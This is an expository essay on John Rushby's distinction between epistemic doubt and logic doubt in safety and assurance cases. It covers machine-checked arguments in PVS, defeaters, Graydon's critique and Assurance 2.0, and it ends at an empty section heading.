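# Epistemic doubt and logic doubt in system assurance

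## Assurance cases and the two kinds of doubt about them

An assurance case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system has some critical property. When that property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Regulators in several industries require one before a system enters service, and someone must then decide how far to trust it. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2013) proposed that distrust of such a case has only two sources. A reader can doubt the knowledge of the system and its world that the case relies on, or the reasoning from that knowledge.

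An invented example shows the difference. A car maker claims that its new model stops within 45 metres when braking from 100 km/h on a dry, level road. The engineers offer two findings: the car applies full braking within 0.1 seconds of the driver pressing the pedal, and under full braking it slows by 9 metres per second every second. A car that slows from speed v at a constant rate a travels v²/2a before it stops. At 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second), that distance is 42.9 metres, so the engineers conclude that the claim holds.

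One reader objects that the test drivers measured the deceleration on new tyres. On worn tyres the figure might be 7 instead of 9, and the car would then need 55 metres. This is epistemic doubt, which is doubt about whether our knowledge of the system, its requirements, environment and hazards is accurate and complete. Rechecking the arithmetic will not settle it, so somebody has to measure the deceleration on worn tyres.

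A second reader accepts both findings but notices that the calculation leaves out the 2.8 metres the car can cover in the 0.1 seconds before full braking begins. Adding this distance brings the total to 45.6 metres, so the engineers' own figures do not support their claim. This is logic doubt, which is doubt about whether the claim follows from the knowledge, and nobody needs a test track to raise or resolve it.

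### Claims, argument and evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, describe an assurance case as a composition of claims, argument and evidence. Claims are statements, usually in ordinary language, about the system or its design, construction or environment. Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument is all the steps that lead from the evidence to the top claim, on which the decision rests. Each step either justifies a claim from smaller claims or brings in a piece of evidence. A diagram of the case looks roughly like a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence and assumptions at the leaves.

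In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises (the statements it takes as given) are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The braking argument with the missing 2.8 metres is invalid even if every measurement is perfect. Including that distance and raising the claim to 46 metres makes the argument valid, though worn tyres may still make it unsound. People cannot be certain that a statement about tyres or pilots is true, so assurance practitioners accept premises that the developers have justified to a very high standard.

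An assurance case differs from older ways of certifying a system by including an explicit argument. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces the approach largely to Britain. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals without prescribing methods. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Nuclear engineers introduced the structured argument. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design in which computers performed safety-critical functions, including shutdown, and the engineers found they had no good way to fit computers into a narrative safety report, so they wrote down why the evidence was enough.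 The US Food and Drug Administration later adopted the approach and requires a safety case for infusion pumps.

Other fields still work from guidelines. DO-178C, the guidance for commercial aircraft software, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs, such as tracing requirements to code and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. It does not record why meeting these objectives makes the software fit to fly. Rushby presumes the committee that chose the objectives had such an argument in mind, and he treats any submission for certification as an assurance case, even if its claims and argument are implicit. His two kinds of doubt therefore apply to aircraft software too, but without a written argument it is hard to tell which step a doubt concerns.

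Developers build the system and write a case that gives true and compelling reasons for believing it safe, and assessors, who may act for a regulator, accept or reject the case. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that assessors review the case without repeating the developers' work, though they may commission their own analyses. Both groups are prone to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for information that supports what one already believes, and a case written for a single system may have few independent readers. Rushby says this shortage of review is his largest concern about the method.

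One remedy is to search deliberately for defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would undermine belief in a claim or in a step of the argument. Rushby compares a defeater to a hazard, a condition of a system that could lead to harm. "The test drivers used new tyres" is a defeater, and so is "the sum leaves out the first 0.1 seconds". *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sets out a common classification with three types. Undermining defeaters give reasons why evidence may be unreliable, undercutting defeaters identify an inference whose premises could be true while its conclusion is false, and rebutting defeaters give reasons why a claim may be false. This classification matches Rushby's division fairly well. An undermining defeater raises epistemic doubt and an undercutting one raises logic doubt. A rebutting defeater, such as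 a report that one of the cars took 60 metres to stop, shows that something is wrong, but the developers still have to find out which sort of mistake they made.

### Rushby's division

Rushby came to safety cases from formal verification, which is machine-checked mathematical proof that a design or program satisfies a formal specification. *Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010), his first extended treatment of the subject, started from the worry that the case for a real system is very large, so a human reviewer might not notice a small change that made a sound case unsound. He suggested putting the parts of the argument that lend themselves to it into formal logic, having a machine check them, and reserving expert reviewers for the evidence and assumptions. This 2010 proposal already contained his practical programme, but he had not yet presented it as a division between two kinds of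 doubt.

That came through a series of lectures. The title slide of Rushby's talk at the SafeComp conference in September 2013 lists seven earlier versions, going back to December 2010. In *Logic and Epistemology in Assurance Cases*, a talk given in Sydney in April 2013, Rushby (2013) said there are "exactly two kinds of doubt". He took the word "epistemic" from epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with what knowledge is and how people come by it, and he admitted that he had hoped for more help from philosophers. They offered insights and challenges but no answers, and he concluded that the accuracy and completeness of engineers' knowledge of the world seemed a question for engineering.

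The paper for the September conference introduces the division with a question that people in formal methods often ask: how does a safety case differ from a formal verification, when both lead from premises to a conclusion?

Rushby distinguishes formal verification from safety cases partly by the properties they are meant to establish. Formal verification is meant to establish correctness, the agreement of one description of a system with another, typically of a program with its specification. A safety case is meant to establish what Rushby calls perfection. He defines a failure as any violation of the critical claims, a fault as the cause of a failure, and a perfect system as one with no fault that could cause a critical failure. Perfection is broader than correctness. Engineers could prove that a car's braking program meets its specification and still sell a dangerous car, because the specification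 is wrong, the compiler mistranslates the program, or the processor does not behave as the proof assumed.

In commercial aviation, the distinction between correctness and perfection roughly matches the division of work between software engineers and systems engineers. Systems engineers develop and assess the requirements for a whole aircraft system under separate guidelines. Software engineers then work under DO-178C, where an early objective is to establish that the top-level software requirements agree with those system requirements. All later objectives concern correctness, down to the running program.

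The rest of his answer concerns the premises. People doing formal verification generally take the premises and conclusion as given and show that the conclusion follows. Anyone writing a safety case must also justify that the premises are true of the actual system, and that the formal conclusion means in the real world what they need it to mean. In a passage that Bloomfield and Rushby quote, Cliff Jones, one of the creators of the specification language VDM, similarly argued that the most anyone can prove, even in theory, is that a program satisfies a formal specification, and that mathematical argument cannot show whether the specification "actually does something useful".

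Rushby argues that if a machine has checked every inference in a safety case, an evaluator who trusts the machine can stop worrying about the inferences and turn to the premises. In a pure verification, the premises are the axioms and the formal models of the system and its surroundings. In a full safety case, they also include experts' informal judgements, for instance that a list of hazards is adequate. Rushby claims that all these premises are epistemic, because they record what people know, or think they know, about the system's context, requirements, environment, design, construction and hazards.

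Much of the claim's force comes from the structure of an argument. If a case consists of starting points and steps, any objection must be to a starting point or a step, so very little is left to prove. The more substantive claim is that everything at the leaves is a matter of knowledge and everything above them can become a matter of logic. But Rushby counts questions about the meaning of the conclusion as epistemic, even though the conclusion is at the top of the tree, so "leaf" and "epistemic" are not quite equivalent even in his own account. Later critics have questioned more forcefully whether two kinds of doubt are enough.

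Rushby has kept the division but changed the terms. In the 2015 report he separates evidential steps, where people weigh evidence until they are willing to treat a claim as settled, from reasoning steps, where smaller claims must entail a larger one. The same division, with epistemology at the leaves and logic at the interior nodes, appears on a page about assurance cases at SRI International, the research institute where he worked. According to that page, the idea was first sketched in the 2013 paper.

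### Verification and validation

As evidence that the division is not new, Rushby cites two questions that engineers have long asked. In verification they ask "did I build the system right?", and in validation they ask "did I build the right system?" He assigns verification to logic and validation to epistemology. In the slides for the September talk, which share the paper's title, Rushby (2013) restates the questions for people who work with proofs as whether they truly proved the theorems and whether they proved the right ones.

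For the car, verification would show that the braking program implements its specification. Validation would check whether 45 metres on a dry road is what a driver needs, and whether the specification covers rain.

Rushby's parallel supports the claim that practitioners already sense a difference between the two concerns. It gives weaker support to the claim that there are only two, since practitioners could habitually ask two questions and overlook a third. The parallel is also imperfect in daily work. Much industrial verification consists of tests and reviews, and a test examines only some of a program's behaviour. An engineer who infers from a thousand passed tests that the program is correct is relying on evidence about it, and doubts about that evidence are epistemic. The parallel therefore holds best where verification means proof.

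### A correct proof that need not persuade

Rushby illustrates the gap between proof and belief with an argument from theology. In 1078 Anselm of Canterbury defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and argued that God must exist because a being that existed only in the mind would not meet that definition. In *The Ontological Argument in PVS*, Rushby (2013) wrote a version of the argument in the language of PVS, SRI's verification system, and used the system to prove that the conclusion follows from the premises.

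The formal version needs surprisingly little. It has a collection of beings and a relation "greater than", with the condition that of any two different beings at least one is greater than the other. A being counts as greatest if no being is greater than it. Rushby then adds three axioms:

- Some being is greatest.
- Some being really exists.
- Any being that really exists is greater than any being that does not.

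There can be only one greatest being, because if there were two, one would be greater. Suppose this being does not really exist. Then some other being really exists, by the second axiom, and is greater than the greatest one, by the third, which is impossible. So the greatest being really exists. Proving the final theorem took ten routine steps in PVS.

Many readers will find no error in this argument and still not be persuaded by it that God exists. Their logic doubt is gone, but they may still doubt the premises, such as that some being is greatest, or the meaning of the words, such as whether "the greatest being", in this thin formal sense, means God. Rushby's own work illustrates the second doubt. To show that his axioms do not contradict one another, he let the beings be the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, ..., read "greater than" as "smaller than", and read "really exists" as "is less than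 4". All the axioms hold under this reading, in which the greatest being is zero and the theorem is that zero is less than four.

He also noticed that the premises nearly contain the conclusion. The first axiom comes close to asserting that there is a god, the condition on "greater than" makes it unique, and the third axiom makes it real. In 2013 he judged that his version was not outright circular, but that a close variant, arguably nearer to Anselm's text, was. Rushby (2020) reached a harsher verdict in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, where he proposed three criteria for when a premise begs the question and found that every formalisation he examined met at least one.

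Rushby points out a limit to the comparison with safety cases. Anselm needed to compel belief in one interpretation, so a rival interpretation about numbers damages his argument. For an engineer, it does no harm that the same formulas could also describe something else, as long as the axioms are true of the car in question and the conclusion states a property that matters for it. In both cases, though, someone must still check the premises against the world after the proof is done, and ask whether the theorem means what its readers think it means. For a safety case, that includes asking whether the proved properties together amount to safety, a question about completeness that is harder than it looks.

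### Epistemic doubt and chance

Risk analysis distinguishes epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. This older distinction is easy to confuse with the one between epistemic and logic doubt because both use the word "epistemic". Rushby explains the older distinction in the September slides, using a coin as an example.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability p. Even someone who knows p exactly cannot predict how many heads will come up in 100 tosses. If p is one half, the number will usually fall between 40 and 60, and further study cannot narrow that range. This is aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world. Someone who does not know p also has epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world. They can reduce it by tossing the coin many times, finding out how the mint made it, or looking up the record of similar coins, each of which improves their estimate of p.

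Logic doubt is neither aleatory nor epistemic uncertainty. A stranger who estimates p well can still miscalculate the chance of three heads in a row, and that mistake comes from neither the coin's randomness nor ignorance of the coin. Aleatory uncertainty need not be a doubt about an assurance case, because developers can state it in a claim, for example that a flight control system's probability of dangerous failure is below one in a billion per hour. A reader may accept that claim completely and still be unsure whether any particular flight will be safe.

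Rushby makes much the same distinction in his 2015 report. He separates uncertainty in the world, such as random hardware failures, from imperfection in the reasoning and evidence of the case. Engineers can do little about randomness except measure it and design for it, but they can control the imperfections. Those imperfections divide into epistemic doubt and logic doubt. In the braking example, the variation in stopping distance between runs is aleatory, ignorance about worn tyres is epistemic, and the missing 2.8 metres is a fault of logic.

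Epistemic doubt is also broader than epistemic uncertainty in scientific modelling, which often centres on the value of a parameter. In the coin example, the stranger does not know p but assumes that there is a p and that the tosses are independent. A reader of an assurance case may doubt that the model has the right form, or suspect that a hazard has been overlooked.

### Where human judgement should go

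Rushby uses the distinction to divide the work of reviewing safety cases between computers and people. Computers can check whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, and he quotes Leibniz's hope that disputants would one day settle their controversies by saying "let us calculate". Judging whether the premises describe the world takes experience and insight. Rushby calls tracing inferences through a huge document "an essentially clerical task", and he would give it to a machine so that reviewers could concentrate on the premises. He considers reducing epistemic doubt the main challenge in safety cases.

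Designers can also use the distinction, because they can to some extent trade one kind of doubt for the other. Rushby's example is a system that must keep working when some of its components fail. Its designers may assume that components fail only in a few specific ways, such as falling silent. The mechanism for handling failures can then be simple, but real components may not fail in just those ways. Alternatively, the designers may assume nothing about how a faulty component behaves, and allow even for one that sends different values to different recipients (a Byzantine fault). This removes the epistemic doubt about how components fail, but it requires a more complex mechanism, which increases the logic doubt about whether the mechanism works. Rushby recommends weaker assumptions because this trade is worthwhile if machines can resolve logic doubt with little effort.

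His advice to reviewers depends on the same condition. They could not safely leave the reasoning to a machine if its results were doubtful or if putting a case into logic introduced new mistakes. He called his 2013 proposals "deliberately speculative" and suggested that others try them to see whether they work. The slides state that formal verification can eliminate logic doubt, with a caveat about the soundness of the methods and tools, while the paper claims only that it can largely do so.

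## Logic doubt: checking the reasoning by machine

A theorem prover is a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, and it often finds the steps of the proof itself. To use one on an assurance case, engineers must first rewrite the argument in a formal language. This is awkward for safety cases because many of their steps depend on reports, experience and professional opinion, which a prover cannot assess.

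### Recording a judgement without proving it

In 2010 Rushby proposed leaving such judgements whole and recording only that somebody had made them. Suppose a team has studied a system and written a report on its hazards. The formal argument then contains a symbol that stands for the report, and this premise:

> If the hazard report is a good document, the hazards of this system are H1, H2 and H3.

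"Good document" has no built-in meaning. Reviewers who have read the report and accept it add another premise, that the report is a good document, and the prover then derives the list of hazards. Without this premise, it cannot derive the list or anything that depends on it. Rushby admitted that the deduction is trivial, but he wanted it because it records that the report exists, which claim the report supports, and whether the reviewers, as well as the developers, have accepted it.

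In his 2013 conference paper, Rushby compared such premises to a proof rule that reads "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. Such a rule can justify any claim an expert is willing to endorse, so he recommended breaking a long expert justification into smaller ones connected by explicit reasoning. The prover can then check that reasoning, and each expert vouches for less.

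The choice of formula can also make a judgement look more objective than it is. Rushby considered a formula that ranges over all possible hazards and picks out the real ones, but rejected it because it suggests that a complete list of possible hazards exists. A function that returns the system's hazards is nearly equivalent. It represents all of hazard identification with one symbol, and the developers have to defend that identification openly as human judgement.

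These arguments need a fairly rich logic, with sets, arithmetic and statements about every member of a set. No program can settle every question in such a logic, but Rushby expected little trouble in practice because he found safety arguments "large, but simple". Solvers that test whether logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold together could already handle thousands of them in seconds. His own example needed few changes for PVS, which checked it in seconds.

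### Holloway's case in PVS

Rushby took the example from a 2008 working paper by the NASA researcher Michael Holloway. *Safety Case Notations* presents one small argument in five text formats, for readers who don't work well with diagrams. The argument concerns a control system with a primary and a secondary protection system. Its top claim is that the control system is acceptably safe, and the developers have identified three hazards.

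| Hazard | Severity | What the developers claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | not stated | The hazard can no longer occur | Formal verification |
| H2 | catastrophic | Less than one chance in a million per year | Fault tree analysis |
| H3 | major | Less than one chance in a thousand per year | Fault tree analysis |

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The two probabilities match the limits that the developers' own environment sets for catastrophic and major hazards. According to the last paragraph, number 6 in Rushby's numbering, the developers built the primary protection system to integrity level 4 and the secondary to level 2. An integrity level is a grade of rigour in the development process.

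Rushby (2013), in *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, translated this argument into PVS. He marked premises that come from evidence with one keyword and rules of reasoning with another. PVS treats the two keywords as synonyms, so the distinction is there only for human readers. The premises from evidence are these:

- H2 is catastrophic and H3 is major.
- The developers worked to level 4 with respect to H2 and to level 2 with respect to H3.
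- H1, H2 and H3 are all the hazards of this system, for this claim and in this context.

He then added two rules:

- A system handles a hazard if the hazard is catastrophic and the developers worked to level 4, or if the hazard is major and they worked to level 2.
- A system is safe if it handles every one of its hazards.

The proof is short. H2 is catastrophic and the developers worked to level 4, so the system handles H2. H3 is major and they worked to level 2, so the system handles H3. A similar premise, based on the formal verification, covers H1. These are the only hazards, by the completeness premise, so the system handles every hazard and is therefore safe by the last rule.

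A proof this short can be checked without a computer, and Rushby said that the example was too small to show the main attraction of his approach, which is that it should scale to large cases. As soon as he began to formalise the original text, however, he saw that paragraph 6 did not connect properly to the rest. Holloway gives the integrity levels of the two protection systems but does not say which hazard each level relates to, or what it adds to the fault tree analysis. Rushby supposed that a fuller version would supply the link: the fault tree for H2 is presumably based on the assumption that the primary system's software rarely fails, and development to level 4 is meant to ensure that.

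One of Holloway's five formats imitates a school geometry proof, with statements in one column and reasons in the other. It has the same gap, which is easy to miss because the reason listed is "given". In PVS, the proof cannot be completed until the author writes a premise linking the integrity level to the hazard. But Rushby noticed the gap himself while translating the argument, before PVS had checked anything, so his example is better evidence for writing an argument out precisely than for checking it by machine.

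PVS could not check whether the new link was true. The proof depends mostly on the rule that level 4 is enough for a catastrophic hazard, yet Rushby had written in 2010 that there was no clear justification for matching integrity levels to failure probabilities. His two formal versions of the case also differ. The 2010 version accepts a hazard as mitigated only if the fault tree gives a low enough probability and the integrity level is high enough, but the rule he printed in 2013 leaves out the probability. In 2010 he also set the level for catastrophic hazards at 5, "in some scale", where Holloway has 4. The proof succeeds in every variant because a prover checks formulas only against other formulas, so a human reader has to check whether they match Holloway's document.

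### The reviewers' challenge

Rushby then imagined sceptical reviewers who notice that the case treats H2 and H3 separately and worry about both happening together. This is a standard concern with paired protection systems, which may both fail on the same occasion. PVS had already proved the system safe without anyone considering this possibility, because the proof took as a premise that the list of three hazards was complete.

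The developers could include the top levels of the fault trees in the formal argument, which would make any assumption of independence visible. Rushby took a simpler approach, in which the developers add a joint hazard, H23, to the list and classify it as catastrophic. They also add a rule that any system handling both H2 and H3 also handles H23. With this rule, the proof succeeds again.

The reviewers doubt the rule, because the developers assessed each protection system in isolation. To let them explore the doubt, Rushby attached a switch to the premise, which he called a defeater predicate. A premise p with a switch d becomes

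¬d ⇒ p,

which reads "if d is false, then p". While d is false the premise works as before. When a reviewer sets d to true, the premise drops out of the argument. The reviewers do this to the rule about H23, and PVS can no longer prove that the system is safe.

The developers reply with new evidence that the same pair of protection systems has already handled a similar hazard in another system, in a similar context. They add a rule that such experience is enough, and the proof succeeds. The reviewers are unsure whether the two contexts are similar enough, so they switch this rule off too, and the proof fails again.

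Finally the developers argue that each line of justification has its flaws but that the two together are sufficient. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. The reviewers agree to a compromise: either of their doubts may be right, but not both. If d₁ is the switch on the rule about integrity levels and d₂ the switch on the rule about prior use, the new premise is

¬(d₁ ∧ d₂).

PVS can now prove safety without an assumption about which rule is good. If d₁ is false, the integrity levels show that the system handles H23. If d₁ is true, d₂ must be false, so prior use shows the same thing.

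| Stage | Rule from integrity levels | Rule from prior use | Can PVS prove safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers add H23 | on | not yet written | yes |
| Reviewers doubt the first rule | off | not yet written | no |
| Developers cite prior use | off | on | yes |
| Reviewers doubt the similarity | off | off | no |
| Reviewers accept that one rule holds | either | either | yes |

That compromise is a strong premise because it rules out both doubts being right. Rushby speaks of independent legs, but independence alone would not justify the premise. If each doubt independently had a one in ten chance of being right, both would be right one time in a hundred. The reviewers have to decide whether the formal case can acceptably treat that as impossible.

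The example also shows that when someone formalises an argument, part of what Rushby calls eliminating logic doubt is turning it into epistemic doubt about a rule. The reviewers objected to rules, which most readers would call steps of reasoning. But whether two protection systems tend to fail together is a fact about the equipment, and once the developers had written the rule down, it was one more premise that somebody had to justify. Some doubt therefore remains, but formalising the argument still helps because a written rule is easier to challenge than an unstated inference.

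Logicians have built special logics for conclusions that later information may overturn. In the textbook example, we conclude that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird and birds can fly, then withdraw the conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. These logics have ways of choosing between a general rule and its exception. Rushby thought them undesirable for judging a finished assurance case. If the premises conflict, he wanted the people responsible to settle the conflict and then reason in ordinary logic. His switches serve that purpose, but contradictory premises let a prover prove anything, so every setting of the switches needs a check for contradictions. Rushby could see that his small example had none, but he recommended automating the check for larger ones.

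Reviewers can also work backwards by asserting that the system is unsafe and finding which switches would have to be on for that to be possible. Diagnostic programs search for the faulty component behind a symptom in a similar way. Some solvers supported this kind of search by 2013.

### Can a safety argument be deductive?

A deductive argument is meant to be valid, while an inductive one is meant only to make its conclusion likely, and new evidence may overturn that conclusion. Holloway held that safety arguments are rarely, if ever, deductive. In his geometry-style version of a safety argument, he replaced "prove" with "establish", meaning to establish to some level of confidence.

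Patrick Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, gives the typical example of developers who argue that they manage all the hazards because they searched for hazards adequately and manage every one they found. An accident caused by a hazard they missed would refute this conclusion even if both premises were true. The developers could make the conclusion follow by strengthening the first premise to "we have found all the hazards". Graydon objects that this only moves the inductive step, because someone still has to infer from an adequate search that the list is complete.

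Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, agrees that the argument as a whole is inductive. He wants to confine all the uncertainty to the steps where people weigh evidence and make every step above them deductive. He and Graydon disagree about whether moving the induction there is worth the effort.

One of his reasons is that nobody can understand a large case all at once. If every step is deductive, a reviewer can check each step on its own by asking whether its subclaims imply its claim. An inductive step leaves a gap. If the gap is negligible, the author could just as well have called the step deductive. If another part of the case deals with the gap, the reviewer has to read that part to judge the step.

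His other reason concerns the size of the gap. Suppose the subclaims p₁, ..., pₙ merely suggest the claim c. Some missing assumption a would complete the step:

a ∧ p₁ ∧ ... ∧ pₙ ⇒ c.

If nobody can imagine such an assumption, the step is a fallacy. If the authors know it, they ought to state it. If they do not, Rushby argues, they cannot estimate how doubtful it is, and so cannot say how weak the step is.

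The point about reviewing one step at a time seems the stronger of the two. People can sometimes estimate how much is missing without knowing what is missing. A company whose last fifty hazard analyses each missed something should expect the next one to miss something too, even though it cannot say what. Rushby could reply that this record is evidence and belongs under the premise that the list of hazards is complete. That would be a good place for it, but he would be conceding that the doubt can be estimated.

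Some authors support inductive steps with confidence claims, which strengthen an argument if true but do not invalidate it if false. Rushby found no accepted way to tell how much such claims contribute or when a case has enough of them, and he feared that developers would add many of them to support weak steps. If a confidence claim rules out a circumstance in which the step would fail, he considers it a missing assumption and would add it to the argument as an ordinary subclaim.

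Existing standards raise a harder problem for Rushby, because they deliberately accept less assurance for less dangerous systems. DO-178C, for example, cuts its 71 objectives to 26 for Level D, the lowest level with any. If the argument behind the 71 is deductive and needs all its premises, removing some makes it invalid. Rushby lets developers offer weaker evidence for the same subclaims or restructure the argument, but not simply delete a subclaim. At Level D, for instance, the restructured argument omits the detailed low-level requirements and goes from the high-level requirements to the source code in one larger step. He admits that he prefers weaker evidence to weaker reasoning for a pragmatic reason, which is that reviewers have a rigorous procedure for checking deductive steps but none for inductive ones.

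Strictly deductive steps may also be very hard to write. Rushby answered that assurance is hard, and that an inductive step that looks easier may only hide the difficulty. Authors have some freedom to choose the intermediate claims, much as a mathematician chooses lemmas that make a theorem manageable. Rushby guessed that the method would suit cases about software correctness better than cases about whole-system safety, and he asked for experiments to test this.

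### Toulmin's model of argument

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin rejected formal logic as the standard for practical arguments. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958) he described the parts of an argument differently, and many writers on safety cases cite him. Applied to the car from the previous section, his scheme looks like this:

- The claim is that the car stops within 46 metres.
- The grounds are the measured deceleration and the delay before full braking.
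- The warrant is the formula that leads from those measurements to a distance.
- The backing is the mechanics that justifies the formula.
- The qualifier is a word such as "presumably", which shows how strongly the author holds the claim.
- The rebuttal names the exceptions, here "unless the tyres are worn".

This appeals to safety engineers because the exceptions appear next to the claim, where readers will see them, and the qualifier keeps them from mistaking a probable conclusion for a certain one.

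Toulmin denied that anyone can judge the validity of reasoning separately from the truth of its premises. Rushby thinks this may suit religion or ethics, where people disagree about basic principles. But an assurance case concerns a designed object, and he expects reasonable people who agree on the evidence to accept the conclusion of a sound argument. He also points out that Toulmin wrote for the printed page, where an author had to foresee objections and answer them in advance. A reviewer with a prover can remove an assumption and see at once what fails.

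That second reply deals with Toulmin's rebuttals better than with his qualifiers. Switching off a premise shows what depends on it, but not how firmly anyone should believe it. Engineers also do not always agree on the evidence. In Rushby's own example, the developers and reviewers disagreed about whether experience with a similar system counts as evidence. He can call this a dispute over a premise, but it is also the sort where Toulmin wanted authors to state the backing.

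The two approaches can be combined. In their work on security requirements, Charles Haley and colleagues write an outer argument as a formal proof and support its premises with inner arguments in an extended form of Toulmin's notation. In one example, the proof uses the premise that anyone who presents personnel-department credentials works in that department. The inner argument supports this premise with the claim that honest administrators hand out the credentials in person, and it lists a dishonest member of the department as a possible rebuttal. Graydon notes that some of the group's industrial partners saw no use for the formal part and wanted to go straight to the inner arguments. This is only an anecdote, but it fits Rushby's view that the difficulty lies in the premises. It also gives little reason to expect that engineers will write the proofs.

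### Graydon's doubts about formal arguments

Graydon asked whether formal assurance arguments solve a real problem. He searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety or security arguments and selected twenty papers, three of them by Rushby. Six of the twenty claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in a conclusion. None gave substantial evidence for this, or even that there was a problem formalisation could solve. Graydon credited only Rushby with saying candidly that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed testing.

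Graydon's main argument uses an old distinction between formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is a flaw in the form of an argument, whatever its words mean, such as including the conclusion among the premises. An informal fallacy depends on meaning. Graydon illustrates this with three statements in Prolog, a programming language based on logic: the Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, and anything that belongs to a kind is next to whatever that kind is next to. Prolog derives from these that the Desert Bank, a fictional company, is next to a river. A human reader sees immediately that "bank" has two meanings, but Prolog has only one symbol for both. An earlier study of three real safety cases found seven kinds of fallacy, and according to Graydon none of them was strictly formal.

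PVS would have accepted the Desert Bank argument too. An author who had to define "bank" for the prover might have noticed the mistake, just as Rushby noticed paragraph 6. Nobody in Graydon's survey had measured how often defining terms exposes such mistakes, or how often human reviewers overlook formal fallacies that a machine would find.

He also attacks Rushby's plan to let reviewers concentrate on one premise at a time. A premise may look acceptable until the reader sees what it supports. Suppose developers measure how long a program takes to run, on the false assumption that nothing ever interrupts it. Whether this matters depends on the claims that use the figure, so reviewers still have to follow the reasoning. Rushby's switches help here, because a reviewer can remove the premise and see which claims no longer follow. They help less when an error is a matter of degree, for example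 if the measured time is a few per cent too low.

Graydon's last worry is that people who misread a formal argument may cause more errors than the prover prevents. Managers, operators and mechanical engineers use a safety argument for years after the system enters service, often when planning a change, and many of them never learned formal logic. Rushby presented his proposal as a way to check cases that people had developed in readable notations, not as a replacement for those notations. But if a case has both a readable version and a formal one, someone has to keep them in agreement every time the system changes.

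Graydon sketched several experiments that could answer these questions. In one, some volunteers would review an argument for informal fallacies only, and others would review it for both formal and informal fallacies. The experimenters would compare how long each group took and count the formal fallacies that the reviewers missed. They would also time other volunteers formalising an argument. A further experiment would measure how quickly and how well people from different professions understand formal and informal versions of the same argument.

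Rushby himself had asked for experiments in 2010. He was optimistic because theorem provers had repeatedly found flaws in arguments he had considered "either cast iron, or obvious", though he said he did not know whether such flaws threaten real safety cases. His experience came from formal verification, where proofs can be intricate. If safety arguments are large but simple, as he says, they may contain fewer subtle mistakes for a prover to find.

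### A simpler check in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby have since developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing assurance cases in which the machine does much less. They treat each claim as a single unit and ignore its internal structure. A step means only that if all its subclaims are true, the claim above them is true. Checking the validity of such an argument requires checking only the shape of its diagram. The diagram must be connected and have a single top claim, and every branch must end in evidence or an explicit assumption. Their software, Clarissa/ASCE, enforces these restrictions while people build the case.

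Authors may use only five kinds of step:

- Decomposition divides a claim, for example over components or hazards.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing, such as a design model, with a claim about another, such as the code that implements it.
- Concretion turns a general claim into a precise one.
- Calculation works out one property from others.
- Evidence incorporation links an item of evidence to the claim it directly supports.

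A step usually also has a side-claim, which states what must hold for the subclaims to entail the conclusion. If Holloway's case divided the top claim over hazards, the side-claim would be that H1, H2 and H3 are all the hazards and that the developers had considered them individually and in combination. Having to write "in combination" might have led an author to think of H23 before the reviewers did.

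Difficult proofs are done outside the assurance argument, so readers of the case don't have to follow them. If a verification tool has proved that a program meets its specification, the case contains the claim that the source code satisfies the specification, with the verification result as evidence. Further claims explain which tools the developers used and why those tools should be trusted.

Bloomfield and Rushby still insist that every step be deductive. They call their style natural language deductivism, adopting "with pride" a label that others coined as a criticism. But Clarissa/ASCE does not interpret the claims, so people have to judge, with the help of a written justification, whether a step's subclaims entail its conclusion. A step counts as sound in the software until someone attaches an objection to it. Human reviewers therefore do much of the work that Rushby hoped in 2013 to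 give to machines. The advantage is that people who know no formal logic can read the argument, which partly meets Graydon's concern.

Neither Assurance 2.0 nor PVS would stop a determined author from using a bad rule. One of Graydon's examples is the rule that a program will meet its deadlines if the developers have reviewed the code and it has passed its unit tests. This step has an acceptable form in Assurance 2.0, and the author could enter it as an axiom in PVS, so in both cases a person has to object to it.

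Objections complicate the check for validity, because a claim can then be true, false or unsupported. The software marks a claim as unsupported if an objection to it is upheld or if one of its subclaims turns out to be false. A false subclaim does not show that the claim itself is false, since "if A then B" does not imply "if not A then not B". For example, if the developers of Holloway's system failed to handle H3, they would lose their argument for safety, but this would not prove that an accident will happen.

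A later project tries to automate some of the checking of meaning. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) break each claim into an object, a property and an environment. In "The drone's software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the drone's software, the property is fitness for purpose, and the environment is the one intended for the drone. Their tool translates the whole case into logical rules. A solver called s(CASP) then checks the rules for inconsistencies and gaps, and produces a readable explanation of why a claim does or does not follow.

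The motivating example for the method is a case meant to persuade a father that his son can safely ride to a football game with Tim, a college student. One subclaim is that Tim has never had an accident. A testimonial offered as evidence of his good driving would contradict that subclaim if it also mentioned a minor accident. The case also omits the condition of Tim's car. A check of the argument's structure alone would miss both problems. The method might also catch the Desert Bank error if someone had recorded the company and the riverbank as different objects. People enter these terms by hand or let a language model extract them from the text, though Murugesan and colleagues describe the help from language models as limited so far. A wrong entry would make the solver check an inaccurate version of the case.

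### What machine-checked proof costs

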